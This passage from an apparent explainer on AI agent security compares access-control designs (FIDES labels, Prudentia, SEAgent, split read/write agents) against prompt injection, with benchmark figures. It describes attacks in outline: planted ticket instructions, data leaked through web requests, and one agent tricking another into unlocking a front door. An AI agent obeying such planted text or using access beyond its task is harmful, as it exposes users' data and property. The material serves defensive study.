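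With these policies, the billing agent can open the ticket, continue to the script and write its report for the engineer. Once it has read the ticket, it can't change a customer's record or start the billing job. It also couldn't leak a token through the download counter on Hugging Face, because its choice of which public file to download would carry the token's label to people who aren't allowed to read the token. The policies block this leak only if somebody has classified fetching a web page as sending data.

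Since tools that send data need to satisfy only one policy, an agent that has read nothing untrusted may send confidential data to anyone. This is useful when the user wants to share a private document with someone new. But the policies also allow an agent that misunderstands its user to send one client's contract to another. FIDES therefore protects much better against hijacking than against the agent's own mistakes.

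Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, some of which contain planted instructions. No attacks succeeded with the policies on, but some succeeded against every design, including FIDES, when the policies were off, so the protection came from enforcing the policies rather than hiding the data.

When Costa and colleagues enforced the policies on both FIDES and a basic agent, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks on average with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16 per cent more with o1. With the policies off, FIDES completed 6.3 per cent fewer tasks than the basic agent because of its extra machinery. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably complete more tasks, but the policy engine's decisions don't depend on how capable the model is.

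*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) objects that an attacker can bypass FIDES's enforcement by confusing the language model, because the model carries out all of it. This contradicts Costa and colleagues' description of a separate, deterministic policy engine. Wrong labels seem a more likely weakness. If somebody labels the whole ticketing system as trusted, the engine will let a stranger's ticket direct the agent even when it works correctly.

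Microsoft now includes FIDES in Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Kolluri and colleagues tested FIDES again in 2026, but most of them also worked on the original, so their results are not an independent replication.

### How often labels require a person

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests made labels look worse than they are. On AgentDojo, systems with strict policies completed up to 30 per cent fewer tasks than unprotected agents. But those systems had to finish without help, while in practice a person would have to approve many of the unprotected agent's actions. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for instance, runs read-only tools automatically in Microsoft's code editor but needs the user's approval to run others.

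They therefore counted how many actions in each agent's completed tasks would need a person's approval. On AgentDojo, basic labels reduced the number of approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

Prudentia, a new agent that uses FIDES's enforcement, knows the labels and policies. Before opening hidden data, it has to explain why it needs to and which tools it will call afterwards. It completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on a second benchmark, WASP, but all of WASP's tasks are data-independent, so the billing investigation would be harder.

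Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which means declaring it trustworthy. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. Reading the email would normally make the context untrusted, and the user would have to approve all ten actions. If the user endorses the email, that single approval replaces the ten. This reduces interruptions but makes each one more important, because a user who endorses the email without reading it also endorses any instruction an attacker has planted there.

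Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for confidentiality because whether someone should receive private information depends heavily on the situation. The user has to approve each disclosure.

Their figures come from tests without attacks, and they assume that a person would approve every action needed for a task to succeed. The figures show how often labels would interrupt someone, but not how well that person would recognise a harmful request.

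### Mandatory access control

In mandatory access control, a central authority sets the rules, and ordinary users and programs can't relax them. Ji and colleagues apply this to agents in SEAgent, which records how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases. Before a tool runs, it checks whether the path that led to the call matches a forbidden pattern. One rule stops an agent from making any change of moderate or high sensitivity after it has read unverified outside material. Another stops an agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data.

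Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps each tool in a separate compartment run by its own model. They used AgentDojo to measure attacks and API-Bank, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as booking appointments, to measure ordinary work.

| Measure | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
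| Correct tool calls, tasks with one tool | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with two tools | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with three or more tools | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |
| Time per task with three or more tools | 15.5 s | 64.4 s | 12.8 s |

SEAgent had little effect on the agent's performance in these tests, and in a separate trial each policy check took less than a hundredth of a second. When Ji and colleagues turned on SEAgent's memory of earlier conversations, however, average correctness was 68.3 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for the unprotected agent, and tasks with one tool took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8.

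SEAgent's complete success against attacks needs some qualification, because Ji and colleagues wrote the rules for the kinds of attack they tested, and SEAgent allows anything that no rule forbids. In their second benchmark, attackers steal data by email, and the rule against stealing data covers only the email tool. Opening a web page counts as reading, so the published rules would apparently have allowed the request that leaked data in ShadowLeak. Ji and colleagues don't claim that the rules are complete, and users can add their own.

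SEAgent blocked only two harmless tasks. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or make an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent the false alarms, but since almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also let an attacker's edit influence a patient's records.

### One agent to read and another to write

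A company can also give the two kinds of access to two agents. Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing when a job includes both gathering evidence and fixing the problems it reveals. In the billing case, one agent would investigate with broad read access, and a second would repair the import script without access to tickets or logs. An attacker who hijacked the first agent through a ticket couldn't use it to edit the script, and couldn't hijack the second agent the same way because it can't read tickets.

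The second agent still needs to know what to repair, so the first must send it a message. Under Biba's rules, a message from an agent that has read strangers' text is no more trustworthy than that text. If the second agent treats the message as an instruction, an attacker who wrote some of the text can use the first agent to direct the second.

Ji and colleagues showed how this can happen in another smart home. A search agent the owner had installed from an outside source had no access to the locks. It asked all the other agents to unlock the front door, and the agent in charge of the locks did so. The attack also worked when the search agent wasn't malicious but had read planted text. Fixing the plan beforehand helps only partly. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a plan to find a company report on the web, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls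 the website can't add a step, but their text can still reach the chief executive in an email that appears to come from a colleague's agent.

Secrets can also pass between agents in messages. If the reading agent includes a password in its message and the writing agent can publish code, the password may become public, even though neither agent could have leaked it alone.

A fixed form like the one suggested for the agent's report, with a cause, a file and a line number, has no field where an attacker could insert sentences. The attacker can still influence which file the writing agent changes. In the case of the daughter's access, changing one ID was enough. The form's list of causes also has to include the right one. If none of them mentions imported customers, the reading agent can't explain what it found, and the writing agent may repair the wrong thing.

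### The billing investigation under five designs

The table compares the designs on the billing fault. In each case the agent works overnight, can write only to its folder and its draft report, and can open web pages.

| Design | What the agent finds | What could leak | What could change | How often it asks a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed broad reading, narrow writing | The fault in the import script | Anything in the code, logs and tickets | The folder and draft, and anything a stray password unlocks | Never |
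| Fixed narrow grant | The blank currency, but not where it came from | The billing code and log | The folder and draft, and the customer database through the billing job's password | Never, but the engineer has to continue the search |
| Permissions derived from the task | Probably only the blank currency | Whatever the software thought necessary | As with the narrow grant, if the billing code is included | Never, or once to confirm the permissions |
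| Permissions requested during the work | The fault in the import script, once somebody has answered | The billing code and log, and whatever a person approved | As with the narrow grant | Three times |
| Wide reading with labels | The fault in the import script | Secrets in the report, but only to people allowed to read them | The folder and draft | Never for the engineer's report, but once to inform the sales team |

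All five designs expose the database password because even the narrowest grant includes the billing job's configuration file, which contains it. Restricting read access doesn't protect a secret in a file the agent has to read. Moving the password out of that file would help in all five designs.

Labels give the best result here, but the last row assumes that every log, ticket and script has an accurate list of readers, and many companies have nothing so precise. The labels also apply only to tool calls, not to what a program does once it is running. If the agent's test script connects to the database by itself, the policy engine checks only the request to run the script, so the sandbox has to block the connection.

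Having the agent request permissions as it works requires no labels and exposes much less than broad read access does. When an engineer is investigating a fault during the day, answering the agent's three questions may be little trouble. Overnight, with no one there to answer, the agent would probably get no further than the billing log and code.

### How grants widen over the months

Permissions that suit an agent's first task may not suit its later ones. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because this is quick and the job seems to involve only reading. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it broader access than intended instead of designing a new role. Microsoft presents this as a common pattern but gives no figures. The team's first grant is the one that the case for broad reading recommends, and the agent keeps that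 wide access when it gains the ability to write.

Excess permissions were common before AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud accounts in which users and programs used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8 per cent had more access than they needed. The cloud figure is hard to apply to exploratory work, where an agent leaves nearly all its permissions unused even if it needed a wide choice of what to read.

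Systems that adapt access can also become more permissive over time. Permissions in AC4A last until somebody removes them, so an agent that received write access to change one appointment could later use it to delete another on the same day. When SEAgent asks the user about a suspicious action, the user can answer "Always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception to rules that are supposed to be mandatory.

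Expiry dates prevent some of this. Microsoft recommends that extra permissions end when the job that required them ends, and warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, an agent can get read permission for at most 60 minutes and write permission for at most 20.

They also propose adjusting the agent's permanent permissions according to use. Software suggests that the owner make a permission permanent if the agent keeps borrowing it, and remove a permanent one that goes unused for long enough. This suits routine work better than investigations. The billing agent might not need the sales team's scripts again for a year, and it could have lost access to them by the next faulty import.
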